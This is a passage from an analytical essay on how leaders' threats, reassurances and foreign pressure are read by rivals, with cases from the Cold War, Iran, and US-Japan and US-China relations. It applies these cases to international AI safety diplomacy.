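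Bush tried to separate Iran's rulers from its people, saying that "an unelected few repress the Iranian people's hope for freedom". Reformers might have used that line, since unelected clerics were blocking their laws. But Khatami could hardly agree with an American president who had just called his country evil. He denounced the speech, and two weeks later large crowds chanted against the United States at the anniversary of the Iranian revolution.

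The best direct evidence of harm comes from Ryan Crocker, an American diplomat who was holding quiet talks with Iranian officials at the time. He told *The New Yorker* in 2013 that his Iranian counterpart had complained that the speech had damaged him personally, and that Qassem Soleimani, a powerful commander in the Revolutionary Guards, was furious. But this is one man's memory of events eleven years earlier, and contacts continued after the speech. James Dobbins, the American envoy for Afghanistan, recalled that Iran offered in March 2002 to help train the new Afghan army, and that Washington did not take up the offer.

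Conservatives won Iran's local elections in 2003, parliament in 2004 and the presidency in 2005, but the speech had little to do with these wins. Judges had been closing reformist newspapers since 2000. The Guardian Council, a conservative body that vets laws and candidates, blocked Khatami's main bills and barred more than 2,000 people from running for parliament in 2004. Many disappointed reformist voters did not vote.

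A poll in September 2002 found that about three-quarters of respondents still favoured talks with the United States. The authorities responded by arresting the pollsters. Most people therefore still supported dialogue after the speech, but the speech plausibly made that position riskier to defend in public.

### Why a provocation can work on both countries

Khrushchev and Bush led their governments, but hostile statements by people with much less power can also influence both countries. Baliga and Sjöström (2012) model how this happens in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. The leaders of countries A and B each choose a hawkish or a dovish action at the same time. A hawkish action reduces a leader's payoff by *c*, which differs between leaders and which the other leader does not know. A leader who is hawkish against a dove gains *μ*, and one who is dovish against a hawk loses *d*. If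 both are dovish, both get 0.

The table shows one leader's payoffs when *c* is 4. In the complements column, *μ* is 2 and *d* is 6. In the substitutes column, *μ* is 6 and *d* is 2.

| Own action | Rival's action | Strategic complements | Strategic substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Hawkish | −4 | −4 |
| Hawkish | Dovish | −2 | 2 |
| Dovish | Hawkish | −6 | −2 |
| Dovish | Dovish | 0 | 0 |

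When *d* is larger than *μ*, actions are strategic complements, meaning that toughness by one country makes toughness more attractive to the other. This leader would match whatever the rival did. When *μ* is larger than *d*, actions are strategic substitutes, and the leader would back down before a hawk and take advantage of a dove.

If the leader thinks the rival will be hawkish with probability *p*, the net gain from being hawkish is *μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p*. This equals 4*p* − 2 for complements and 2 − 4*p* for substitutes. If alarming news raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, the gain under complements rises from −0.4 to +0.4, so a dovish leader turns hawkish. Under substitutes, the gain falls from +0.4 to −0.4, so a hawkish leader backs down.

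Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist in country A, who knows how A's leader feels about conflict and can only send a public message. Everyone knows what the extremist wants. A hawkish extremist wants A to be tough but would prefer B to be gentle, so provoking B has a downside. The extremist benefits overall only if A's leader is wavering, meaning the leader would choose the dovish action when calm but the hawkish one when frightened.

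When each leader is more inclined to get tough if the other does, B's leader infers from the extremist's provocation that A's leader is wavering and about to turn hawkish, and therefore gets tough. A's leader expects this and gets tough too. Each is right about the other, but both would have been better off without the extremist. Even the extremist's silence does harm, because B's leader infers from it that A's leader is not one of the waverers, most of whom would have been peaceful if left alone.

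Provocation doesn't work for a hawkish extremist in A when the two sides' actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that each side backs down if it expects the other to be tougher. If a provocation made B tougher, A's leader would back down, which is the opposite of what the extremist wants. The extremist would therefore never provoke B, and nobody learns anything from what the extremist says. A dovish extremist can have an effect by holding a peace rally that signals A will yield. A then becomes more dovish, but B becomes more hawkish.

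If the two leaders agreed to ignore provocations, their promises would prove little, because even a leader who planned to be harsh would want the other to be gentle. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström show that if responding harshly brings enough extra popularity, then under some further assumptions the hostile outcome is the only possible one. Doves' fear of looking naive has the same effect as this gain in popularity.

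It is often hard to tell which case applies. The First World War is the usual example of a spiral of fear, and the Second World War of a failure to deter. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) found that actions are substitutes when conflict is very damaging or when moving first brings little advantage. People who see AI development as a race think moving first brings an enormous advantage. That belief makes actions more likely to be complements, the case in which provocations work.

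Officials can also talk themselves into a race by leaving out the possibility that neither side will race. Baliga (2023), in *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, officials considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and they favoured building, but they did not mention that neither might build.

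The model fits Khrushchev and Bush poorly because its extremist is a third party, whereas they were making the decisions themselves. It better fits a general or a legislator, such as an American senator who announces an AI arms race. Baliga and Sjöström add that provocateurs have more power when foreigners cannot tell them apart from the country's top leaders.

### When threats are informative, and when silence is worse

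Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that rivals can learn from each other's threats even when the threats are easy to make. Many scholars have doubted this, since a bluffing government would make the same threats. Trager's reason is that a threat can harm the government that makes it if the other side believes it. The threatened country may arm, find new allies or strike first, and a government that cares little about the issue will not want to run that risk.

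In 1876 Germany privately told Russia that a lasting weakening of Austria-Hungary would be against German interests. Germany knew that this warning might drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's worst enemy. The Russians concluded that Germany was serious.

Trager's numerical example shows how much a threat can convey. The target initially sees a 14 per cent chance that the other country would fight over an issue. Governments in the example make a threat 46 per cent of the time, and those willing to fight always make one. A threat therefore raises the target's estimate to 31 per cent, roughly 14 in 46, and silence lowers it to zero. The target backs down after 66 per cent of threats, and after the other 34 per cent it prepares for war and attacks. It never backs down after silence. Trager chose these numbers for illustration, but they show why hawks and doves can both find support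 in the same threat.

When Khrushchev and Kennedy met in Vienna in June 1961, each threatened war over Berlin, and neither backed down. That August Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American forces around the world. Kennedy told his military chiefs that the United States might want "to take the initiative" in escalating to nuclear war. Trager argues that each leader learned from the other's threat and became more dangerous to the other as a result.

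Trager also suggests that the "axis of evil" speech may have conveyed American resolve, because it risked Iran retaliating by obstructing the United States in Iraq. American intelligence later judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. By then the United States had invaded Iraq and inspectors were examining Iran's nuclear sites. Either is a likelier reason for the halt than a speech from early 2002, though people who favour blunt speech could cite the halt in their support.

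A better argument for bluntness is that a government may hide its hostility to catch its rival unprepared. Trager's example is Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without first threatening to, because a threat would probably have led Iraq to ready its air defences.

The Soviet Union tried something similar in Cuba. In early September 1962 the Soviet ambassador assured the Americans that Moscow would do nothing to raise tensions before the November congressional elections. On 11 September the official news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had no need to station missiles in any other country, "for instance Cuba". According to Mihalka, the first ship carrying the missiles had arrived three days earlier.

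Kennedy had been resisting demands for tougher action against Cuba, and the discovery of the missiles in October made his restraint look foolish. An open threat in September would also have strengthened his critics, but it would not have given them proof that Soviet assurances were worthless.

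## Reassurance: when conciliatory words are believed

Americans learned to distrust Soviet assurances after the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. Yet in August 1963, less than a year after Kennedy found out about the missiles, the two governments signed a treaty ending their nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Either each side had come to believe some of what the other said, or the treaty did not require them to.

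Reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one, because a promise of peace usually lacks the risk that, in Trager's account, makes threats informative. A government planning an attack wants its rival to relax, so it will talk about peace at least as warmly as a government that means it.

### The arithmetic of belief

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, so an insincere speaker could make it too. A costly signal is an act or statement that an insincere speaker would avoid because it would require too great a sacrifice.

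A rival's call for AI safety is evidence of sincerity only if sincere governments are more likely to make it than cheats are. If 50 of 100 possible rival governments would keep to a limit on AI and the other 50 would sign it and cheat, a listener who cannot tell them apart should put the chance of facing a sincere one at 0.5. If 40 of the sincere governments but only 20 of the cheats would call for AI safety, then 40 of the 60 governments that would make the call are sincere, and hearing it should raise the listener's estimate to about 0.67. If 40 of the cheats would also make the call, the estimate should stay at 40/80, or 0.5.

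Odds make the calculation easier for other starting beliefs. The listener multiplies the odds that the rival is sincere by how many times more likely a sincere rival is to make the statement than an insincere one. If that number is two, a sceptic who starts at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to odds of 1 to 2, or a belief of 0.33. Bloc C in the earlier example needed a belief above 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2. Someone who starts at 0.5 gets there with a statement that a sincere rival is just over one and a half times as likely to make. The sceptic needs one that a sincere rival is more than six times as likely to make, so hawks and doves who reason equally well can still disagree about the same speech.

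A government's silence is also evidence about its sincerity. In the first case, ten of the sincere governments and thirty of the cheats would say nothing, so a listener who hears nothing should lower the probability that the government is sincere from 0.5 to 0.25. This may be why leaders keep repeating assurances that people barely believe.

Sacrifices make reassurance more believable because they deter cheats. Suppose a cheat would gain 5 by getting the other side to relax. It would give a speech, since that requires no sacrifice, but it wouldn't destroy missiles it plans to use, because it would lose 8. A sincere government might lose only 2 by destroying the same missiles, and it would gain more than that from an agreement. If 40 of the sincere governments but only 2 of the cheats would destroy their missiles, a government that does so raises the other side's belief that it is sincere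 to 40/42, or about 0.95.

Conciliatory words can also be credible if saying them puts the speaker at political risk at home. Malenkov's warning about nuclear war, for example, gave his rivals in Moscow something to use against him. A foreigner who knew this had a reason to take the warning more seriously than ordinary Soviet talk of peace.

### Osgood's proposal

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way for a government to be believed by a rival that barely trusts it. He had noticed that each superpower quickly matched the other's military moves, and he thought they could match conciliatory moves too. In October 1961 he told a Harvard student group that rivals would misunderstand words until deeds made them clear, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases,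 or making the American early warning system work in both directions to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

Osgood published his rules for such steps in a book the next year. He called the plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. Under his rules, which the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quoted at length, a government should announce each step before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond in some form. It should begin with small risks and take larger ones only as the rival reciprocates. It should also vary the steps so that the rival cannot predict them, and continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing.

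The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes the early steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. An insincere rival could also take such steps at little risk, so each one should change belief only a little. If every step is one and a half times as likely from a sincere rival as from an insincere one, a sceptic who starts with a 0.2 probability that the rival is sincere reaches 0.27 after the first step and 0.46 after the third, and passes 0.6 only after the fifth. This assumes that each step is new evidence. Five speeches with the same content would count for little more than one, which is a good reason for Osgood's rule about variety.

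In his mid-1960s essay *Unilateral Initiatives*, Horowitz sympathised with the idea but doubted that it suited the Cold War. He thought peaceful gestures might frighten workers in arms factories, whose jobs depended on the rivalry. He also argued that competition had become so useful to both political systems that their leaders might not respond even to a sincere offer.

### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

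Kennedy tried something like Osgood's plan in 1963, perhaps without meaning to. According to the Belfer Center article, he knew Osgood's book. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond a single speech.

Kennedy gave that speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and said that both countries had a deep interest in halting the arms race. He also announced that test ban talks would soon begin in Moscow and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

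Kennedy gave up less with this pledge than it seemed, because the United States could not yet conduct the tests he promised to hold off on. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a top-secret account from that summer, explains that officials expected the Soviet Union to start a new series of atmospheric tests soon, while the United States would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964. Khrushchev had already agreed to the talks in private, so they were not a concession either. The *New York Times* called his agreement the "big new fact" in the speech, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*.

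Kennedy took a political risk at home by giving the speech seventeen months before he expected to face the voters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*, the Columbus *Dispatch* called it an "appeasement cue". A Soviet official who read the American papers could see that the speech was doing the president some political harm.

Soviet citizens could read the speech too. Murrow (1963), in *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*, told Kennedy within days that the government newspaper *Izvestia* had printed it in full. The Soviet government also broadcast a translation, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On 19 June it stopped jamming the Voice of America, the American government's foreign radio station, and did not start again until 1968. Lipien, writing for the Cold War Radio Museum, quotes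 a former Lithuanian communications minister who thought the Soviet aim was propaganda. Even so, Khrushchev had let millions of people read Kennedy's criticisms of communism along with the friendly passages. If he had only wanted to look agreeable, he could have printed extracts.

Khrushchev followed this with actions. Five days after the speech he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days the two governments had agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline". On 2 July, in East Berlin, he offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

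The August memorandum shows how this offer affected an argument inside the American government. On 13 June, three days after Kennedy's speech, officials met to discuss what to propose in Moscow. The Defense Department preferred an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, partly to avoid a comprehensive test ban. Averell Harriman, the chief negotiator, was not optimistic about the trip, and others thought even less of a partial ban. After Khrushchev's offer, the partial ban "got considerably more serious attention". Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had raised the idea at the June meeting, and Khrushchev had now made it look achievable. The memorandum is better evidence than timing alone because someone inside the government wrote it within weeks.

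The influence of Kennedy's speech on Khrushchev is harder to judge. On 26 July Khrushchev told Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. But negotiators had finished the treaty the day before, so by then he risked little by praising the speech.

Khrushchev had other reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban crisis had frightened both governments, and people in many countries were protesting about radioactive fallout (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). In a telegram from Moscow that July, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev's first concern was his quarrel with the Chinese communists, who opposed the treaty. China would look isolated if it refused to sign and most other countries signed. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations quotes this telegram, and it does not mention Kennedy's speech.

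The final treaty also needed little trust. For years the two sides had argued over inspections, which the Americans wanted so they could catch secret underground tests and the Soviets regarded as spying. Tests in the atmosphere could be detected from abroad, so banning them did not require inspections. In terms of the earlier example, the negotiators had reduced what each side would lose if the other cheated, so each needed less confidence in the other.

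Kennedy still had to win over his own hawks. Kimball and Boese report that he gained the military chiefs' support by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but ending the most visible tests also weakened public pressure for a complete ban, which made the advocates' next campaign harder.

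The exchange of gestures stalled that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought the Kennedy administration had grown uneasy because the policy was working. Soviet leaders were making offers of their own, which Washington would have to answer. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was close.

### From Brezhnev's denial to Gorbachev's cuts

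In a speech in Tula on 18 January 1977, two days before Jimmy Carter became president, Brezhnev denied that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. The timing suggests that he meant Washington to hear him, but American hawks dismissed the denial as propaganda. The Soviet Union had recently begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe, and it had more than a hundred in place by the end of 1979. A leader seeking superiority would also have given that speech and deployed those missiles.

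Brezhnev may have been sincere. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat who studied Soviet military thinking, regarded the Tula speech as part of a real change in doctrine. If he was right, American hawks reached the wrong conclusion, but they had no good way of knowing that from the speech, because an insincere leader could have said the same things. This problem hurts sincere leaders, who may not be believed, as well as the listeners who misjudge them.

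Gorbachev began with a gesture that seemed to require almost as little sacrifice. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, pointing out that the Soviets had just completed a burst of testing and could easily pause. But Gorbachev repeatedly extended the moratorium, which lasted more than eighteen months, while the United States carried out over twenty tests. Each extension was a greater sacrifice, because his weapons designers were waiting while their American counterparts worked. This was close to Osgood's advice to continue even without a response, and *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) examines whether Gorbachev was using Osgood's strategy.

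American supporters of a test ban could now point to a rival that had stopped testing. In February 1986 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 148 to urge Reagan to seek a comprehensive ban. In August it voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union held back too. The Soviet moratorium probably helped by making that condition look realistic. But many members would have supported a limit anyway, since the House had already backed a nuclear freeze in 1983, two years before Gorbachev took power, and it voted for testing limits again in 1987, after Soviet tests had resumed.

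The measure approved in August never became law. Democratic leaders dropped it in October 1986 to avoid constraining Reagan just before he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Although Gorbachev's moratorium had given the advocates an argument for the measure, his willingness to meet Reagan then helped their opponents argue against it.

When Gorbachev wrote to Reagan proposing nuclear reductions, some officials wanted to dismiss the letter as a publicity stunt. Reagan preferred to accept the overall goals and start working out the details, reasoning in his diary that this would expose the proposal if it was a stunt (quoted in Goldfien 2025, *To Agree or Not to Agree*). This is a useful response to cheap talk because accepting a specific offer tests it, whereas Brezhnev said nothing at Tula that anyone could have accepted.

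On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking for anything in return. He promised to withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, a withdrawal that Western governments could observe. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed those divisions, so a government planning one would have been very reluctant to give them up.

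Even this did not convince everyone. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming president's national security adviser, said on television in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble in the Western alliance. At that point Gorbachev had only announced the cuts. In May, with the withdrawals under way, President George H. W. Bush proposed reducing American and Soviet troops in Europe to equal levels.

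### Whether a hawk or a dove should speak

Audiences at home and abroad may trust different speakers. Americans often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a president with a long anticommunist record could improve relations with a communist government without looking weak.

*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models a game between two countries that distrust each other and do not know whether cooperation is possible. The game has two rounds. After seeing the first, voters in one country choose between a more hawkish and a more dovish party. When trust is low but conflict would be very damaging, the leader most likely to make the first move toward cooperation is a moderate from the hawkish party. Doves are better at getting the rival to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk started it. One plausible reason is that if a dove makes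 a deal and loses the next election, the deal passes to a hawk, who may be less willing to keep it.

In survey experiments, Mattes and Weeks (2019, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*) found that hawks were better placed at home than doves to start making peace with an enemy, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and came to see the hawk as a moderate.

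In 2021 the same two researchers tested how a foreign audience responds to a conciliatory move. They surveyed 2,389 American adults in April and 2,186 in May. Everyone read about a tense rivalry between the United States and Russia in the Arctic in 2027, in which the Russian president announced that he was closing bases there. The researchers randomly varied whether he favoured military solutions or diplomacy, and whether he closed one base or most of them. Russia was the stronger power in the Arctic in the April survey, and the United States was in the May survey. Respondents then said whether the United States should reduce its own bases.

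| Stronger in the Arctic | Russian bases closed | Support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | 3 points (not significant) |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When a dovish Russian leader closed a single base, Americans were 31 points more likely to say he wanted peace than when a hawk did the same, and this gap was the same in both surveys. But this greater trust did not always make them want to reciprocate. When Russia would still have been stronger after closing one base, few respondents wanted to reciprocate, whether the leader was a hawk or a dove. Closing seven bases, which reversed the local balance, raised support for reciprocating from 18 to 44 per cent, a bigger effect than a dovish reputation had in any version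 of the experiment.

The researchers expected a large concession to help hawks catch up, but found no significant evidence that it did. The results were similar among respondents whose education, income and interest in politics resembled those of political elites, though this does not show how actual officials would react. Every respondent read about at least one base closure, so the surveys do not show what a speech alone would have achieved.

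*Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (Clare 2014) gives a different reason for governments to favour foreign doves. If a dove faces a hawkish opposition, the rival has an incentive to concede more, because a dove who wins no concessions may lose office to a hawk. By this argument, outspoken American hawks could help a dovish president get better terms from Beijing on AI, as long as the Chinese leadership cared who won the next American election.

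Goldfien argues that whether hawks or doves are better placed to offer conciliation depends on the political system. Hawks have the advantage in democracies because elected leaders need voters to trust them. Doves have it in autocracies, where leaders face no real elections and can do without that trust, because doves are more eager to make peace. Foreign leaders recognise the hawks' advantage in democracies. Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" because they could do what the left only talked about, and Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that Americans trusted him. Gorbachev's own dovishness helped in the United States, where twice as many people viewed him favourably as unfavourably in December 1987.

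Goldfien's evidence comes from two successes, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. In both, a democratic hawk dealt with an autocratic dove. These cases show how such a pair can succeed, but not how often it fails or whether another pair would have done as well. Malenkov is an awkward case for the theory because he was a dove in an autocracy and his rivals attacked him for it. Goldfien expects senior figures in an autocracy to know enough about foreign affairs to judge a policy on its merits, but their knowledge gives a dove little protection if they also want his job.

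These results suggest that a known hawk can win Americans' support for an AI safety agreement more easily than a dove can, but only if the hawk is acting out of character. Senator Banks is still behaving like a hawk when he calls for AI oversight and chip controls. His reputation would help most if he proposed a deal with Beijing.

An American hawk's reputation would count against him in Beijing if Chinese listeners react as Americans did in the Arctic surveys. Likewise, Americans who see Xi as a hawk will discount his appeals for AI safety more than they would a dove's. An American hawk would struggle to avoid this problem by sounding tough at home and friendly abroad, because Chinese officials read American speeches, and the tough ones are why Americans would trust him with a deal.

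## Outside pressure: when it helps reformers and when it hurts them

Outside pressure is a public demand by a foreign government or group that a country change what it does, with or without a threat. Unlike mere hostility, it specifies something the country could do. In the "axis of evil" speech, Bush condemned Iran without asking for a particular policy, so Khatami could not have answered with a bill or a budget. A demand might match what someone in the other country already wants.

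### American pressure on Japan

In 1989 the United States had a large trade deficit with Japan, and Congress wanted action. A 1988 law required the government to name countries that traded unfairly and to demand reforms under threat of sanctions. President George H. W. Bush's administration named Japan, but only over three industries. It raised its broader complaints in gentler talks, the Structural Impediments Initiative, where it pressed Japan on five policies.

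*Two-level games and bargaining outcomes* (Schoppa, 1993) compares the results of American demands on Japan across five issues. A review of *Bargaining with Japan*, Schoppa's 1997 book on the subject, points out that American power over Japan cannot explain why some demands succeeded and others failed, because the same two governments discussed all five issues in the same period.

| Issue | What Japan did | Support inside Japan |
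|---|---|---|
| Public investment | Promised 430 trillion yen over ten years | Economic Planning Agency |
| Large shops | Loosened the law that held up new stores | Trade ministry, big retail chains |
| Land | Changed taxes and building rules, and went beyond its promise | Reformist economists |
| Competition law | Made vague promises of tougher enforcement | Fair Trade Commission, a weak agency |
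| Business groups (*keiretsu*) | Changed little | Very little |

Japan's law on large shops shows how pressure could help. It let small shopkeepers delay new supermarkets and department stores, sometimes for seven or eight years. Openings of large stores fell from 1,605 in 1979 to 499 in 1985. Officials at the trade ministry told Schoppa that they had long wanted to loosen the law but that the shopkeepers were too powerful. American pressure gave these officials an excuse. They often described the Japanese reaction to American pressure as *shoganai*, "it can't be helped". The ministry also compensated the shopkeepers with a large new subsidy for shopping districts.

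Schoppa calls one American method participation expansion, which means bringing people into a decision that a small group used to control. The American negotiators did this partly by giving the White House's Council of Economic Advisers equal rank in their delegation, so that its Japanese counterpart would also have equal rank. That counterpart, the Economic Planning Agency, sympathised with several American demands. At press conferences the Americans presented themselves as champions of the Japanese consumer. Putting all the issues into the same talks also divided the ministries. Finance officials who had never cared about shops now had a reason to urge concessions on shops, because these might spare their own budget.

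On land, the Americans used what Schoppa calls alternative specification, which means they offered a solution to a problem the Japanese already recognised. Land had become extremely expensive, and the government was looking for ideas. Two Japanese economists, Yukio Noguchi and Tokunosuke Hasegawa, worked with the Americans preparing for the talks. Both also joined the official committee whose work helped lead to the 1991 land tax reforms.

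Both methods differ slightly from reverberation in Putnam's sense, because they can work without changing anyone's mind. The Americans gave people who already agreed with them a part in the decision or an argument to use. Few people in Japan agreed with them about the *keiretsu* (groups of companies that own shares in each other and prefer to trade with each other), so on that issue they had almost nobody to help. Their competition demands did have the support of the Fair Trade Commission, but it was too weak to get more than promises to "continue to make efforts" against bid-rigging.

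This reasoning risks being circular, because an analyst can nearly always find hidden support for a policy after it has passed. Evidence of support from before the pressure began would be more convincing. Schoppa has this for the shops law, because published reports from 1988 had already called for reform, but such support is harder to show where he relies on later interviews. It is also unclear who started the pressure. Glen Fukushima, a former American trade official, suggested that some Japanese officials had colluded with the Americans. Schoppa replied that even if they had asked for the pressure, they could not have made the changes without it. That seems right, but if successful pressure is often invited, we can learn little from its record about demands that nobody in the target country wanted.

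Environmental campaigns against Japan also had mixed results. *Foreign Pressure and the Japanese Policymaking Process* (Miyaoka, 1997) describes how, by 1992, Japan had changed its policies on ozone depletion, drift-net fishing and African ivory after strong international criticism. Japan did not substantially change its policies on scientific whaling or tropical timber, which suggests those industries successfully resisted.

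### Why the pressure stopped working

Until the early 1990s, Japan gave in to American trade pressure more readily than any other major trading partner, but it then became much more resistant. *The Social Context in Coercive International Bargaining* (Schoppa 1999) describes how President Bill Clinton demanded numerical targets for imports and Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa let their February 1994 summit fail rather than agree. In 1995 Clinton threatened tariffs on $6 billion of luxury cars, then settled for voluntary plans from Japanese carmakers that the United States agreed were not commitments. The next year, in a dispute over photographic film, Japan refused to negotiate under threat at all. The United States took the case to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and lost on all the major points.

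In explaining why American pressure began to fail, Schoppa puts more weight on whether the Japanese thought it was legitimate than on Japan's declining dependence on American buyers. That dependence fell gradually over twenty-five years, while the failures came suddenly. During the Cold War, Japanese officials saw their country as the junior partner in an alliance with the United States and tolerated its demands. They stopped seeing Japan that way when the Soviet Union collapsed. The new WTO also gave them a court to appeal to, which made American threats look like rule-breaking.

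Japan had also lost trust in American promises. In 1986 it had agreed to help foreign companies reach "their goal" of a fifth of its semiconductor market, and the Americans soon treated the goal as a guarantee. In 1992 Japanese carmakers announced voluntary plans to buy American parts, and two years later the Clinton administration demanded that the Japanese government fulfill them. Robert Zoellick, who had helped negotiate the car deal, said of such ambiguous agreements that "you can't blame the Japanese for not trusting the U.S." A reformer who argues for a concession needs to be able to say that it will satisfy the foreigners, and after these two episodes no Japanese official could say so with much confidence.

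Yet pressure also had a slower effect that neither government had planned. In the mid-1980s Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone wanted to placate American critics, so he asked a group of reformist economists, led by the former central banker Haruo Maekawa, to write reports praising free markets in time for his summits with Reagan. Most people in both countries dismissed the reports as window dressing. But the government had published them under its own name, so reformers could use them even though it had been insincere. As Schoppa recounts in *Gaiatsu, Learning, and Japan's Emerging Economic Liberalism* (*gaiatsu* is Japanese for foreign pressure), reformers kept citing the reports, and American negotiators quoted them back to the Japanese. A second commission in 1993 also timed its report for a prime minister's trip to Washington, and some of its members later attacked the government on television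 for not following its recommendations. By the end of the 1990s the reformers' views had become orthodox, although a long recession probably did more to persuade people than any report.

### Tests of backlash

Japan was an American ally, and an American demand is much more likely to look like an attack in a rival country such as China. Researchers have run survey experiments there to find out how citizens react to outside pressure.

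American politicians complained for years that China kept its currency cheap to help its exporters, and some threatened tariffs unless it let the currency rise. Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, tested how such threats changed Chinese opinion. They considered three ways a threat could do this: by changing people's interests, since refusing the demand might now bring punishment, by arousing their national identity, or by giving them information about the policy. They concluded that pressure can reduce support for the change foreigners want, because it leads people to revise their beliefs about who gains and who loses from that change.

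Foreign pressure can also turn people against a policy without wounding their pride, by changing their view of who would benefit. A Chinese family that buys imported goods would benefit from a stronger currency. But if the family hears that Washington is threatening China to get one, it may reasonably conclude that the change would mostly help Americans. The Bank for International Settlements' endorsement was evidence in favor of the German stimulus, but an endorsement from a government that wants an advantage over yours is evidence against the policy.

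A rival's actions have a similar effect. In three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021, news of American protectionism reduced respondents' support for trade (Steinberg and Tan 2022, *Public responses to foreign protectionism*). Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same result. Some of the drop came from a wish to retaliate against the United States, but respondents also became less willing to trade with other countries. A Chinese adviser who argues for scientific exchange with Europe could therefore lose support because of Washington's actions.

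Criticism of a country's human rights record is a closer parallel to AI safety, because the critics say they are acting on principle. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, analysed Chinese state media reports of foreign pressure and ran an experiment on how Chinese citizens reacted to pressure over women's rights. When the criticism came from a rival, people tended to think about defending their country rather than about the women concerned, and became more satisfied with their government's behaviour. He argues that governments like China's can use foreign pressure to keep popular support while continuing the abuses.

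If so, the Chinese public hears a biased sample of American criticism. State media can pass on only the statements most likely to annoy readers. Officials and advisers, who can read the American originals, may react quite differently from the people in these experiments.

Rochelle Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), explains why so much criticism comes from the countries least able to persuade. A government risks little by criticising a rival, and may even welcome a defiant reply that makes the rival look bad. Criticising a friend could do more good but might damage a valuable relationship. Terman and Erik Voeten had found support for this in *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), which studied a United Nations procedure in which governments review each other's human rights records. Governments went easier on their strategic partners, but those partners accepted their criticisms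 more often than similar ones from other countries, though accepting a recommendation does not ensure that a government will carry it out.

International criticism sometimes helps reformers instead of causing a backlash. Gruffydd-Jones himself notes in a later article that in some experiments it made people more critical of their own government and more supportive of reform. Pressure can also win a concession without persuading anyone, if the critics control something the government wants. In September 1993, China released its most famous dissident, Wei Jingsheng, nine days before the vote on whether Beijing would host the 2000 Olympics. Gruffydd-Jones reports that many people took this as proof that China yields to foreign pressure. Beijing lost the vote, and the police detained Wei again the following spring. Liu Xiaobo's cause attracted just as much attention, but he was in prison when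 he won the Nobel Peace Prize and later died in custody, according to Inkstick's *Protest Projection, Part II*.

A government's reply can also weaken foreign support for its domestic critics. In the experiments in *Does Defiance Work*, Americans read that Japan or China had rejected foreign criticism of its human rights record. Defiance made them more supportive of Japan but not of China. In these disputes it also reduced their support for the local people whose rights were at stake. Reformers may therefore lose some foreign supporters, as well as standing at home, when a campaign provokes an angry reply.

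### Three explanations of the Soviet reforms

None of these experiments involved people with the power to change policy. A few such people did change policy in the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and scholars have argued since about whether Western pressure helped them.

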